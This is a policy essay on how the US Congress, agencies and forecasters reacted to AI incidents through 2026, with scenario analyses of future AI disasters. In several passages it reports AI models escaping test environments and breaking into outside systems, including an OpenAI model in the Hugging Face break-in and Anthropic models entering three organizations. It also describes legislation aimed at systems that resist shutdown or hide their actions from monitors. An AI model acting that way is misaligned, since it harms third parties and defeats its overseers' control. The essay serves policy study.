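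On September 8, a researcher named Jacob Coxon announced that he had quit Anthropic after four months. He wrote that people building AI believed it "could kill us all by the end of the decade." Two Anthropic employees, Evan Hubinger and Samuel Marks, publicly agreed that AI could cause human extinction.

These warnings seem to have alarmed Congress at least as much as the July break-in had. Solender (2026) reports in *Congress gripped by AI panic after doomsday warnings* that dozens of members, mostly Democrats, called for urgent action within days. The reaction can't be attributed to the warnings alone, because they came seven weeks after OpenAI's disclosure, and members had already begun to worry about AI systems acting on their own. But the warnings were easier to understand than the July incident, which required an explanation of test environments and stolen passwords, and they came from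 a person willing to give up company shares to deliver them.

Some politicians rejected the warnings. One senior House Democrat told Solender that Coxon was wrong and that extreme predictions usually damage the credibility of whoever makes them. Trump called the issue a "hoax."

By then, the leaders of Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI were asking for more government oversight, according to ABC News' *Tech CEOs call for AI regulation* (2026). The president's opposition, disagreement over what to pass, and lack of time were larger obstacles to a law than industry resistance, although a company can support regulation in general and still oppose a particular bill. The House had only four more days in session before the November election. Some Democrats wanted Johnson to postpone the recess until Congress had passed safeguards, according to CBS News' *As AI rhetoric heats up, Congress stalls on action*.

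Bullis (2026), in *Congress wrestles with AI development. Here are five bills to watch*, counts dozens of AI bills in the House and Senate, including some meant to help the industry grow. The table shows the main safety proposals.

| Proposal | Sponsors | Main idea | Progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Kill Switch Act | Lieu (D), Moran (R) | Emergency shutdowns | Lieu still wanted a vote in late November |
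| Security audits | Six House members from both parties | Independent auditors check the most powerful models | Proposed in July |
| Frontier AI frameworks | Obernolte (R), Trahan (D) | Developers publish safety plans; states cannot regulate AI development for three years | Too little support in September |
| Federal testing program | Hawley (R), Blumenthal (D) | The Energy Department tests advanced AI | No timetable for a vote in September |
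| AI Emergency Button Act | Kennedy (R) | Developers build in a way to shut models down | Blocked in the Senate in September |
| Pause on advanced AI | Sanders (I), Casar (D) | A halt to development | No timetable for a vote in September |
| Stop Rogue AI Act | Lawler (R), Gottheimer (D) | National standards for identifying and monitoring AI agents | Introduced, but not law |

Kennedy's modest bill failed, although he thought it was the only one with a chance in the near term because it left companies in control of the shutdown mechanism. He had planned to ask for unanimous consent, a shortcut that a single senator can block. *Congress’ AI safety window is closing* (Everett and Gold, 2026) quotes him as saying that a broader AI bill "would be impossible" before the election and probably afterward too.

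The dispute over state laws was another obstacle. Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) reports that some safety advocates and Democrats disliked the Obernolte and Trahan bill because of its three-year ban on state rules. A similar disagreement had held up the Oil Pollution Act. Several competing bills can also leave Congress without the single alternative that Kingdon thought it needed.

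In late September, Trump met AI executives and said they had signed a voluntary accord under which the industry would effectively police itself. On October 4, he put Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, in charge of a new "Super Intelligence Force." Its purposes included keeping America ahead in AI and protecting the public, according to Associated Press' *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026). The force is an early example of a new body that might outlast the alarm, but its role is to coordinate policy, which is very different from licensing AI training.

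### What the election and the polls can show

Democrats won both houses in November and will control the Congress that meets in January 2027. Many Democrats had already described AI regulation as work for that Congress. Smith (2026), in *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, thinks their win could bring a federal standard and tougher oversight.

To enact a law, a new majority still needs the president's signature or a two-thirds vote in each house to override a veto. Before the election, Trump had promised to become "Mr. Veto" if Republicans lost. AI safety has supporters in both parties, so a narrow bill might pass anyway. Lieu, whom House Democrats chose as their caucus chair, was pushing for a vote on the AI Kill Switch Act before the old Congress ended, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026).

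Polls provide little evidence that the July incident changed people's minds. The Alliance for Secure AI, an advocacy group, told Giella that 81% of voters in its poll just before the election wanted candidates who support AI safety. That is ten points more than the share who supported slowing AI development through regulation in the 2023 survey, but the surveys were three years apart, and it is much easier to support "safety" than a slowdown. A useful comparison would need answers to the same question from similar groups shortly before and after July 21.

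Other events that autumn would complicate even that comparison. By November, voters had heard about Coxon's resignation, the bank attacks in South Korea and the Binance theft, and many had strong views about data centers near their homes. The election result is consistent with existing supporters of regulation coming to care more about the issue, but voters had many other reasons to turn against the president's party.

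### The request to pause cryptography research

The last major reaction of the year was to research that had not yet harmed anyone. While testing unreleased models, Anthropic and OpenAI separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the encryption that protects the internet. They told the government, and the discussions stayed secret for months.

On December 3, The New York Times reported that the NSA had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause their cryptography research and confine any further work to a small team that coordinated with the agency. The NSA had made the request weeks earlier, according to *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports* (Faisal, 2026). Intelligence officials feared, among other things, that China might steal the results and use them to break encryption.

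It is unclear how far the companies complied. VandeHei (2026), in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI*, could not establish whether every company had paused. The two companies announced no pause in a joint statement published by Anthropic (2026) on December 5. They said they had restricted access to the findings, tightened security around their most capable models and begun adding safeguards to keep commercial and internal models from helping to develop new attacks. They defended their testing, arguing that finding weaknesses early gives defenders time to act and that slowing legitimate research would not stop adversaries.

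Three days later, the NSA said it was "not slowing down advances in technology," according to The Straits Times' *US NSA says it is collaborating with AI firms* (2026). This contradicts the reports more in tone than in substance, since an agency could want faster progress in general and still ask for a halt to work on one sensitive subject.

If the reports are right, this is the only known case in 2026 of the US government trying to stop part of the research inside frontier developers. It resembles the 2014 pause in funding for certain virus experiments, which also covered only a narrow part of its field. Officials seem to have been more willing to interfere with research when it threatened national security than when a model had escaped from a test. They were also dealing privately with a few companies, so they did not need to persuade Congress or the public.

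### What had become law by early December

None of the safety proposals in the table had become federal law. Federal law did not generally require developers to report an escape like the one in July, have their models tested or get permission before training. Trump's executive order and the September accord both relied on voluntary participation, and the only binding federal restriction on particular frontier models had ended on June 30.

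California and New York had gone further, but their laws on frontier developers predated these incidents, and Covino and colleagues judged that the laws probably would not have required OpenAI to report the July incident.

The government may have had more control than the formal rules gave it. VandeHei reports that the administration had "rejected or pulled back" several models, and compares the NSA's role to a secret regulatory regime. He does not name the models, but the delay of GPT-5.6 in June makes the claim plausible. Hawley also said in September that the administration was already doing some informal testing, and that he wanted a more regular process for it.

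Informal control of this kind can begin within days, which helps in an emergency. It can end just as quickly, without approval from a court or legislature. If a developer privately agrees to delay a model, outsiders can't tell whether the restriction is still in force a year later.

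## Forecasts and models of the reaction to an AI disaster

Nobody died in the incidents of 2026, so predictions about a deadly AI disaster are still based on analogy, theory and judgment. Some writers expect governments to come close to shutting down AI research, while others expect them to do little or even help AI companies build faster. Very few have given probabilities.

### The case for a near shutdown

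lc (2022), a pseudonymous writer on the forum LessWrong, argues in *Yes, AI research will be substantially curtailed* that COVID-19 is a poor guide to how politics would react to an AI disaster. People who doubt that a disaster would change much often cite the pandemic, which killed millions of people without leading governments to do much about the next one. lc responds that a natural disease leaves the public with nobody to blame except some dull institutions, whereas the public could blame an AI disaster on a specific company. If journalists could pin millions of deaths on a big technology company's laboratory, lc would expect "a near shutdown of AI research and maybe much of venture capital."

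lc's two main precedents are Three Mile Island and September 11, and neither supports a shutdown very well. American nuclear power was in decline before the accident. After the attacks, passengers faced new checks while manufacturers kept developing aircraft. lc also expects intelligence agencies to get much larger budgets, as they did after 2001, and they would probably spend some of that money on AI.

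In the post's comments, lc defended a more modest forecast that AI companies would need approvals like those for new drugs or, at the strict end, those a nuclear fusion start-up would face. lc expected this to delay advanced AI "a little."

The argument about blame is better, but it requires an obvious culprit. One commenter imagined a nuclear warhead exploding in a city. In this scenario, some experts blame an AI system that hacked the controls, and others blame human hackers, terrorists or an accident. A year later there is a fairly convincing case against AI, but the public is unsure and the news has moved on. lc imagined a clearer case, in which a company sells an AI agent, customers install it in military equipment and infrastructure, and the agents kill large numbers of people. Because the agent was a released product, officials could respond by restricting releases. Another commenter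 worried that a government might stop the public from buying powerful chips while AI laboratories carried on.

### How a disaster could speed AI up

*Will there be warning shots?*, a page on the website for the 2025 book on superintelligent AI *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, gives reasons to expect a worse response. An AI system able to kill everyone would probably not make a mistake that people could survive and learn from. A survivable disaster would therefore almost have to come from a weaker system, and AI companies could say it revealed little about superintelligence.

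AI companies might even use a disaster to argue for faster development. If a terrorist used AI to start a pandemic, companies could ask for freedom to build a better AI system to defend against pandemics. If the terrorist had tricked the model into helping, companies could say that a smarter model would have noticed.

Good evidence supports this prediction for disasters caused by misuse. The anthrax letters led to far more research on dangerous pathogens, and South Korea responded to the bank attacks by considering rules that would let banks use more AI. The prediction is less convincing for loss of control, because it would be odd to make a model more capable after it escaped by being too capable. OpenAI's July incident also showed that a frontier model can do something plainly alarming that people survive, but Congress passed no law in response, which fits the page's general pessimism.

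The page's main historical example is gain-of-function research. After COVID-19, experts could not rule out a laboratory leak, few scientists did the riskiest work, and its benefits seemed small. A ban should have been easy, but the research continued in most of the world. This account is slightly too pessimistic about the United States, which ordered another pause in federal funding in May 2025.

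If Anyone Builds It suggests that politicians could use a minor AI disaster to ban superintelligence, even if a much weaker system caused it, provided that enough of them were ready beforehand. A second example is the reaction to September 11, when the United States overthrew the government of Iraq, which had little to do with the attacks, because some officials already wanted to. This is an extreme version of Kingdon's point that officials turn to policies they already have.

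In *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, Barnett and Scher (2025) want governments to build an "Off Switch," meaning the legal and technical means to halt dangerous AI work, before there is the political will to use it. Governments would need to know who has large numbers of specialized chips, be able to check that nobody was secretly training AI with them, and have a plan for emergencies. But the agenda consists largely of open research questions, about 400 in all, so if a disaster happened soon, governments would probably have to use cruder methods.

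### Why fear might not slow a race

Leaders might take an AI disaster more seriously than an oil spill because the next one could kill them too. Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, offers a model in which even that fear does not slow them down. Two rival countries are racing to deploy artificial general intelligence, AI that can do any intellectual work a person can. The first to deploy is the leader and the other is the follower. Their expected payoffs are:

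- Leader: (1 − S)πV − (1 − π)D − I
- Follower: SπV − (1 − π)D

V is the value of the prize, S is the follower's share of it, and π is the probability that the system is safe. D is the harm a catastrophe does to each country, and I is what the leader has to invest. The catastrophe term, (1 − π)D, is the same in both lines because a global disaster hurts the follower as much as the leader, so it cancels out when a country compares going first with going second.

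Suppose the prize is worth 100, the investment costs 10, the system has an 80% chance of being safe, and the follower gets nothing. After a warning shot, both countries come to believe that each would lose 500 in a catastrophe instead of 50.

| Cost of a catastrophe | Leader's payoff | Follower's payoff | Advantage of going first | Payoff if nobody deploys |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 60 | −10 | 70 | 0 |
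| 500 | −30 | −100 | 70 | 0 |

After the warning shot, both countries would be better off if neither deployed, but each still gains 70 by deploying first instead of second. Tan calls this the "suicide region" and concludes that a warning shot alone would not stop the race.

The result depends on each country believing that the other will deploy if it doesn't, which Tan assumes because the race is already under way. A 2025 model by Abraham, Kavner and Moon at the research organization RAND differs mainly over whether a country can trust its rival to wait. It starts earlier, when both countries can still choose to be careful. Tan acknowledges their finding that mutual restraint can be stable if the harm from a catastrophe is greater than the advantage of going first.

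Tan's other assumptions matter too. The next table changes one of them at a time, with the cost of a catastrophe at 500.

| Change to the example | Advantage of going first |
|---|---|
| None | 70 |
| The chance that the system is safe falls to 50% | 40 |
| The leader loses 500 in a catastrophe, but the follower loses only 100 | −10 |
| The follower gets 45% of the prize | −2 |
| A regulator charges the leader another 500 if the system fails | −30 |
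| Each country thinks its rival's system is only 60% likely to be safe | 170 |

Tan expects a warning shot to change beliefs about how bad a catastrophe would be. It could also persuade leaders that they are less likely to build a safe system, which would reduce the advantage of going first because building an unsafe system wins no prize. In the example, however, the advantage disappears only if the chance of a safe system falls to 10%.

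Equal losses are a reasonable assumption for human extinction but not for most smaller disasters. If an American company's AI caused a blackout in Texas, the company and the United States would suffer far more than China. The model therefore fits the final stage of a race better than the period when a warning shot is most likely. The follower might also get a substantial share of the prize, since several companies already sell similar AI systems. Tan suggests increasing that share through a treaty to divide the profits.

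A regulator could deliberately make the losses unequal. Tan proposes that a developer deposit money before deployment and forfeit it for deploying without an independent safety certificate. To make the leader take full account of the risk to both countries, the penalty would have to be twice each country's loss from the catastrophe, or 1,000 in the example. Nobody could deposit twice the loss from global ruin, but smaller penalties would help. In the example, any penalty over 350 would remove the advantage of going first. The greater problem is that Tan's players are countries, and no regulator can fine the United States or China, so the proposal would work better for competing companies in one country.

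In the last row, a warning shot speeds up the race. A country that considers its rival reckless has more reason to go first as the stakes rise, and its advantage would be only 80 if the loss from a catastrophe were 50. Developers might reason similarly after a competitor's accident. In August 2026, the month OpenAI announced its first training pause, Anthropic said it did not need to slow down, although it also had commercial reasons to keep going.

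Fear also affects whether a country would support a rule binding both sides, which the calculation leaves out. If each country has an even chance of going first, it can expect to gain 25 from the race when the harm from a catastrophe is set at 50, but to lose 65 when it is set at 500. The warning shot would therefore give both countries a reason to accept a ban, if they could trust each other to obey it. Tan accepts that a disaster could discourage racing by leading governments to change the incentives, so the paper's claim that warning shots "will fail to deter AGI acceleration" is too strong.

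Trust would require monitoring. Tan expects monitoring to calm the race while both countries are far from their goal, but a country that saw the other had nearly reached it might rush to deploy an unsafe system first. The model has no separate stage for training, though a country that might need to deploy at short notice would have a strong reason to keep training.

### Accidents that might lead to a ban

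In *AI Survival Stories*, Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne are more hopeful about the effect of accidents. They treat a worldwide ban on research into more powerful AI as one of four ways humanity could survive. A ban is difficult mainly because people disagree about the danger, AI is very profitable, and nobody wants to stop while rivals continue. An accident could persuade people of the danger. It could also help rivals agree on what to ban, such as the ability that caused the accident.

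The three philosophers expect an accident to be more effective if it is large, clearly caused by AI, and hard to prevent with a small adjustment to the system, but larger accidents are less likely. In an invented example, a small accident has a 50% chance of happening and a 1% chance of then causing a ban, a medium one has a 10% chance of each, and a huge one has a 1% chance of happening and a 60% chance of then causing a ban. The medium accident contributes most to the chance of a ban, at 1%, compared with 0.5% for the small one and 0.6% for the huge one.

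Their most controversial argument is that preventing accidents can have a hidden downside. They imagine that in 2030 a safety tool stops an AI system from destroying a small city. Nobody bans further research, and ten years later a stronger system gets past the tool and destroys humanity. They therefore want some safety researchers to work on "accident leveraging," which means preparing to turn an accident into a ban. They suggest that supporters of this approach may have reason to prefer making companies pay for accidents over requiring licenses in advance, and should blame the whole industry instead of a few bad companies.

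Blaming the whole industry would be difficult, as California's different treatment of Cruise and Waymo showed. Giving up licensing in the hope that an accident will lead to a ban also seems unwise, because an accident is certain to hurt people and may well not produce a ban. Cappelen and colleagues rely partly on the *Hindenburg* and Three Mile Island, which both hit industries already in trouble. They acknowledge that none of their precedents has restricted a technology for a thousand years, roughly the period they have in mind.

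They also illustrate their framework with five invented people, who put the chance of a ban, if science does not stop AI first, at 10%, 20%, 30%, 50% and 90%. These figures are not forecasts, and they cover every route to a ban, including peaceful persuasion.

### Layoffs as an alternative to accidents

In *Automation and Its Discontents*, Sterri and Skjelbred think sudden mass unemployment would be a better route to a ban than an accident. Companies can dismiss a small accident as a glitch, a very large one may come too late, and a dangerous system might hide its intentions until nobody can stop it. Job losses are harder to explain away and would give unions and small businesses a reason to join the campaign. Unions might also coordinate across borders.

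The plan works only if job losses are sudden, because if they are gradual, workers may blame themselves or find other work. Sterri and Skjelbred therefore suggest that people worried about AI might have to support faster automation in the short run and oppose policies that would soften its effects. They admit that this is ethically dubious and could bring an authoritarian government to power. It might also fail if the public found out.

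In *Responses to Critics*, Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne say they know of no case in which labor unrest led to a permanent ban on automation. The Luddites, English textile workers who opposed new machinery in the early 19th century, failed. New Jersey still forbids drivers to pump their own gasoline, but that rule is very small in scope. Unrest in Europe would also do little to change policy in China, and AI becomes harder to give up as businesses come to depend on it more.

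Unemployed workers would also have more reason to demand limits on the use of AI than on research. An accountant who has lost a job to an AI system gains little from a ban on training the next one. Sterri and Skjelbred themselves warn that a ban on deployment probably would not stop investors from funding research into more dangerous systems, which companies could release all at once if the ban ended. To limit frontier development, the labor movement would have to demand much more than its members' immediate interests require.

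### What the companies expect

Some AI executives are planning for the aftermath of a large cyberattack that cuts off financial services, the internet, or even power and water. Curi reported in October 2026 that many people in the industry expected a major event within six to twelve months. OpenAI said it did not treat the scenarios in its exercises as inevitable.

The planners assumed that Democrats would try to shut AI down quickly after such an event. They expected three obstacles:

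- Congress might not understand the technology well enough to act.
- The economy depends heavily on the construction of AI infrastructure, so slowing it could be very costly.
- Attackers could keep using open-weight models that they had already downloaded.

These expectations come from people whose companies would lose money in a shutdown, so they may overstate the obstacles. The third is a good reason to doubt that a shutdown would end attacks, but it would not prevent a government from stopping new training runs in large data centers. The second is a bigger obstacle to halting training, because much of the construction is for future models.

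A Democratic aide told Curi that Washington can put party differences aside in a crisis, as it did during the 2008 financial crisis and COVID-19. But the first big laws in both cases mostly provided money. Similar cooperation after an AI disaster might produce aid for victims and for companies that could not operate.

### The few numerical forecasts

Forecasting sites have asked about pauses in AI training, but the available questions do not cover what would happen after a deadly disaster. Metaculus' *Will OpenAI, Google DeepMind, or Anthropic announce that they are pausing* (2024) asked whether any of the three companies would pause all training runs above a certain size for safety reasons before 2026. The combined estimate of 85 forecasters was 2.5%. *Will OpenAI, DeepMind, or Anthropic announce a pause on large training runs*, a copy of the question on a play-money prediction market, explains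 that a pause of any length counted, which made the terms easy to meet. Traders there put the chance at 12%.

OpenAI's second and broader pause, in September 2026, came less than nine months after the deadline and would probably have counted if it had happened in time. It suggests that short voluntary pauses are more likely than they seemed in 2024. It doesn't prove the forecasters wrong, because it came too late and events with a 2.5% chance sometimes happen. A forecast of government action would need separate evidence.

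Another Metaculus question, on whether a dangerous capability would lead to a pause in training large language models, came closer to covering a warning shot. Its 28 forecasters gave a 3% chance of a pause if a model passed a test of autonomous replication before 2025 and a 1% chance if none did. No model passed, so Metaculus annulled the first forecast and resolved the second as "no."

The forecasters thus thought a pause would be three times as likely given an alarming test result, but still very unlikely. A failed safety test is far less frightening than a thousand deaths, so the 3% estimate is a poor guide to the reaction to a major disaster. A better question would specify the number of deaths and who must attribute them to AI. Forecasters would then estimate the chance that a government stops large training runs within a year, and the chance that the halt is still in force two years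 later.

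## Which incidents would restrict training as well as release

Whether a government would halt large training runs after a disaster depends on the kind of disaster and the legal powers officials have at the time. Agencies with existing powers usually act long before legislatures do, so those powers will probably shape the first response, and bills already drafted will shape what follows.

### Powers in force and powers proposed

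In early December 2026, no American law gave officials a general power to stop a company from training a model. The first three measures in the table are in force, and the rest are proposals.

| Measure | Status | What it could stop | Likely effect on training |
|---|---|---|---|
| US export controls | In force | Foreigners' access to models; sales of chips abroad | Some disruption at home; fewer chips abroad |
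| EU AI Act | In force | Sale of a general-purpose model in the EU | Indirect |
| New York's data-center moratorium | In force for one year from July 2026 | Permits for large data centers | Small and delayed |
| AI Kill Switch Act | In a House committee | Use of a released model | Little |
| Three bills on testing or licensing | Introduced or in draft | Release of dangerous models | Some cost and delay |
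| Federal data-center moratorium | Introduced in March 2026 | Construction and upgrades | Large, but delayed |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | Unveiled in September 2026 | Development of advanced AI | A complete halt for the most advanced models |

Export controls are probably the existing American power that could restrict training most directly. The June order on Anthropic's models covered the company's foreign employees as well as its customers. A similar order on a model still in training could keep many of the developer's researchers from working on it, though that would stretch the law and the company would probably sue. Congress could also tighten the controls on chips. BillTrack50's *AI OVERWATCH Act* (2026) describes a bill, in committee since April, that would require licenses to export certain chips. The bill would limit training in other countries, not in the United States.

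Under the EU's AI Act, the European Commission can require developers of general-purpose models, which can do many kinds of tasks, to reduce a serious risk, restrict sales of a model or withdraw it from the European market. Since August 2, 2026, it has been able to fine developers that don't comply up to 3% of their worldwide revenue. Developers must also assess serious risks that arise while they build a model they intend to sell in Europe. But the act mostly exempts research and testing before a model goes on the market, so a company could keep training in California after the Commission ordered it to withdraw its latest model from Europe.

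New York's moratorium is the clearest current limit on the data centers that training needs. According to Faegre Drinker's *AI Briefing* (2026), Governor Hochul's order of July 14 stops permits for data centers that use 50 megawatts or more while the state studies their environmental effects. A bill from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez would go much further. Washington Examiner's *Bernie Sanders and AOC announce bill placing moratorium on AI data centers* reports that it would halt the construction and upgrading of AI data centers nationwide until Congress passed an AI law that expressly ended the halt. If Congress deadlocked, the nationwide halt would stay in force, much as delay kept Japan's reactors shut. Companies could still train models in the data centers they already had.

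The AI Kill Switch Act is the proposal most obviously designed for an emergency. The draft in the U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) carries the date July 13, eight days before OpenAI disclosed its part in the Hugging Face break-in, so Representative Ted Lieu had a bill ready when the news came. The secretary of homeland security could order a company to stop running a model, cut off its users or shut it down, after consulting the commerce secretary and the director of national intelligence. Several conditions would have to be met first:

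- Developing the system took more than $100 million worth of computing.
- The company offers it to others through a hosted service or something similar, and earned at least $500 million from it in the previous year.
- The system has resisted a shutdown, hidden its actions from monitors, pursued a goal nobody intended, or unintentionally killed at least 10 people or caused $100 million in damage.
- This happened outside structured testing.

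A company could appeal, but asking the secretary to reconsider would not suspend the order. The draft sets no end date for orders. It also requires the company to preserve the model's weights, which would make a shutdown easy to reverse.

The draft does not mention halting training, so a company under an order could continue to build its next model. TechRepublic's *Congress Moves on AI Kill Switch After OpenAI Security Incident* (2026) points out that the July break-in might not have qualified, because it began in a test. Officials could reply that the draft defines red-teaming, one kind of testing, as happening "in a controlled environment," which the models had left. Congress could settle the matter with a short amendment. But some supporters don't want the bill to slow development at all. In a press release from the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, the president of one advocacy group compares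 the bill to brakes, which let a car go faster.

*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes three other bills that would regulate release more thoroughly: the SAFE AI Act, the MONITOR Act and a revised FRONTIER Act. Each would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department to evaluate advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones. The MONITOR Act would also require approval before every release of an advanced model. None of the three would override stronger state laws, which removes one of the disputes that held up earlier bills. The White House's Super Intelligence Force has given frontier developers until December 31 to hire outside safety auditors. An auditor might discover a dangerous ability during training but would need someone else's authority to stop the work.

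Only the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, from Sanders and Representative Greg Casar, would stop frontier training outright. It would pause the development of advanced AI until a new federal department had written safety rules. Afterward, companies would have to submit plans before developing a model and get approval before releasing it, according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026). The bill would permanently ban superintelligence, which *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* defines partly as AI that can "match or exceed" human abilities across a broad range of tasks. That definition might cover some existing models. Violators could spend up to 20 years in prison.

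The pause has no fixed length. The Interior Department took six years to write its well-control rule after Deepwater Horizon, and a new department would have to hire staff before it could start writing rules. Cappelletti (2026), in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, considers the bill unlikely to pass. Even the Alliance for Secure AI, which campaigns for AI safety, praised the bill's sponsors without endorsing the ban. But a bill to stop training is already fully drafted, and after a catastrophe that could matter more than its current support.

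### Criminals use an open-weight model to shut down banks

Suppose criminals use a downloaded model to disable several large banks, and millions of people can't use their accounts for a week. Investigators might identify some of the software fairly quickly, as CrowdStrike did in South Korea, but they would have more trouble showing that the attack depended on a particular model.

Customers would probably blame the criminals and the banks. If the model came from China, politicians would blame China too. Bank regulators would have the most relevant powers, since they could order banks to disconnect vulnerable systems and tighten security. The Kill Switch Act would be nearly useless, because it applies to companies that offer a model through a service they can turn off. The department could revise its definitions to account for how developers distribute weights, but that would not recall the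 copies criminals already had.

Pressure to build defensive AI would be very strong. In July 2026, the Trump administration launched Gold Eagle, a Treasury-led program to find software flaws and speed up repairs. Faegre Drinker reports that the program would use frontier models, including Anthropic's Mythos. After a banking shutdown, the Treasury would probably get more money for the program and ask for better models.

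Fairly good evidence from South Korea and Gold Eagle supports these expectations. The prediction that Congress would ban companies from publishing the weights of powerful models is more speculative. Lieu, for example, has worried more about models whose weights companies don't publish. In an interview reposted by the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu (2026), he argued for his bill by saying that "closed-weight models" were already breaking into other companies. Even if Congress banned publishing weights, developers could keep training models.

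### A model escapes a test and damages a power grid

The scenario most likely to interrupt frontier training is one in which an unreleased model escapes from its developer's internal test and damages equipment that controls a power grid, and hundreds of people die in the resulting winter blackout.

The evidence could be strong because the developer would have records of the test, although outsiders would depend on the developer to share them. With no criminal to blame, the public would blame the developer and probably the model's abilities too. The power company would face questions about its security, but it would look more like a victim.

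The first halt to training would probably be voluntary, like OpenAI's two pauses in 2026. A company whose model had killed people would have even stronger reasons to stop. California could require a report, but it has no general power to order a halt. Federal officials would probably press the developer to stop and might try to use export controls. Even if the Kill Switch Act had passed, it would be poorly suited to this disaster because it doesn't cover unreleased models or incidents in tests.

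Other developers could not easily dismiss the disaster as one company's mistake. After OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic reviewed more than 141,000 of its own test runs and found that its models had entered the systems of three real organizations. If several companies shared a weakness, officials would have the kind of industry-wide evidence that the judge wanted after Deepwater Horizon.

Congress would then have a new reason to regulate training, because a rule on release could not have prevented the deaths. It might take up the Sanders and Casar pause, but a narrower rule seems more likely. Ortega (2025) proposes in *AI threats to national security can be countered through an incident regime* that developers report an incident within 24 hours, and that an agency investigate the cause and require all relevant developers to fix it. Ortega designed the system for released models but notes that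 its central safety documents could also cover internal use. A similar law could require every developer to secure its tests before resuming them.

The prediction that Congress would pass such a law is a guess, because we can't tell from the incidents of 2026 how much difference hundreds of deaths would make. Power companies would want to use AI to find weaknesses in their systems, but they might prefer a model that had already proved reliable to the next, more capable one.

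### A terrorist gets AI help with a pathogen

A terrorist would probably leave records of conversations with the model, unless the model was open-weight. If police found them, the public would hear within days that AI was involved. Investigators would need much longer to establish how much the model had contributed, because the terrorist might also have relied on their own training, published research or other people.

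People would mostly blame the terrorist, and then the developer if its safeguards had failed. The government would probably block access to the model quickly, as it did with Anthropic's models in June. The Kill Switch Act might also apply if at least ten people died, since it covers harmful conduct "unintended by a developer or operator," although it seems to be meant for malfunctions.

Unlike most misuse, this attack could lead to limits on training, because internal tests can reveal the dangerous ability long before release. The Sanders and Casar bill would ban systems with certain warning signs of superintelligence, including the ability to help design biological, chemical or nuclear weapons. A developer could still train a model and comply by leaving some biological data out of the training or by removing the ability afterward.

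The best evidence for this scenario is that the response to the anthrax letters combined tighter rules with more research money. After an attack that used AI, some of the new research money would probably go to AI that designs vaccines and detects outbreaks. That AI would need some of the same biological knowledge as the AI used in the attack, so officials would probably exempt approved laboratories from the strictest limits.

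The comparison is much weaker if the pathogen spreads, because a pandemic could kill millions. Governments would spend the first months on hospitals, vaccines and relief, as they did with COVID-19. Afterward, particularly if they expected another attack, they might impose a broad halt to training, for which there is no good precedent.

### A medical or transport system kills people by mistake

Suppose an AI system sets the wrong drug doses in dozens of hospitals, or a fleet of self-driving buses crashes on the same morning because of the same mistake. Investigators would understand the bus crashes fairly quickly from recordings and vehicle data. The hospital deaths might go unnoticed for months because many of the patients were already seriously ill. By the time a statistical review found the pattern, the public would have no single day of disaster to remember.

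The hospital, bus operator or maker of the product would get most of the blame. Regulators can already withdraw a medical device, suspend a permit or order a recall, and they would almost certainly do so. This prediction has the strongest evidence of any in the four scenarios because regulators' responses to the Boeing 737 MAX and Cruise support it.

The Kill Switch Act would fit this disaster better than it fits the previous three if a large developer ran the underlying model and the errors had killed at least ten people. But shutting down the model would also cut off everyone who used it safely. The draft requires officials to consider the risk to critical infrastructure and whether they could switch to an earlier version. They would probably stop the faulty product first. Similar concerns helped block a simpler bill, John Kennedy's AI Emergency Button Act. Senator Rand Paul objected to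 it in September partly because it might affect medical software that checks prescriptions, according to The Express Tribune's *US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill amid debate over superintelligence risks* (2026).

Errors like these would create little pressure for defensive AI. Manufacturers would promise more reliable models, and that would give developers another reason to keep training. Insurers might restrict the products more than Congress would. Faegre Drinker reports that a company that writes standard insurance policies is considering exclusions for AI agents. A hospital that could not insure an AI system would probably stop using it.

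### How long the restrictions might last

The durations below are judgments based on the closest cases, for a disaster that kills hundreds or a few thousand people. The last column gives the main basis for each estimate.

| Scenario | First restriction | Most durable rule | Effect on training | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bank shutdown | Days or weeks of limits on bank systems | Security duties, for years | None, or faster | South Korea's bank attacks; little evidence on open-weight bans |
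| Grid failure | Developer's own halt, for one to six months | Security rules for internal tests, for five years or more | Months at one company; perhaps weeks at others | OpenAI's pauses; the law is a guess |
| Pathogen attack | Model blocked for weeks or months | Licenses and vetting, for ten years or more | Delays and limits on some abilities | Laboratory rules after 2001 |
| Medical or transport error | Product withdrawn for months or up to two years | Approval rules for that product, possibly for decades | Almost none | Air crashes and self-driving cars |

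The grid estimate is the least certain because it depends on what the developer would have to prove before resuming. OpenAI cut its training off from the internet within weeks. But if a regulator demanded proof that a model would never try to escape, a halt meant to last three months could last for years.

A law could also include a sunset clause. The proposed Energy Department program for testing advanced AI would expire after seven years unless Congress renewed it, according to LegisLetter's *S. 2938*. Developers would have a fixed date to plan their lobbying around, although Congress often renews measures that an agency wants to keep, as it did with the Patriot Act.

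### Foreign models, rivals and government control

The response could depend more on where the model was developed than on how many people died. If a Chinese model caused a disaster in the United States, Washington could ban it and restrict chip exports, but could not order its developer to stop training. American companies would argue that the disaster showed why the United States needed better models. France could not stop the training of an American model either. A binding halt to training is therefore most likely after a disaster in which the victims, the developer and its data centers are all in the same country.

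A rival's conduct would matter most after the grid or pathogen disaster, when limits on training would be a serious option. In September 2026, Trump told the United Nations that "whoever wins superintelligence wins" and promised to stay ahead of China. Casar acknowledged to Roll Call that some people, including some in the technology industry, object to a mandatory American pause without an international agreement. That objection would be much weaker if China halted its own largest training runs after such a disaster. If China continued them, Congress would probably shorten any pause or exempt military work. A rival's conduct would matter much less after a failure of a hospital product, because a government could withdraw the product without falling behind.

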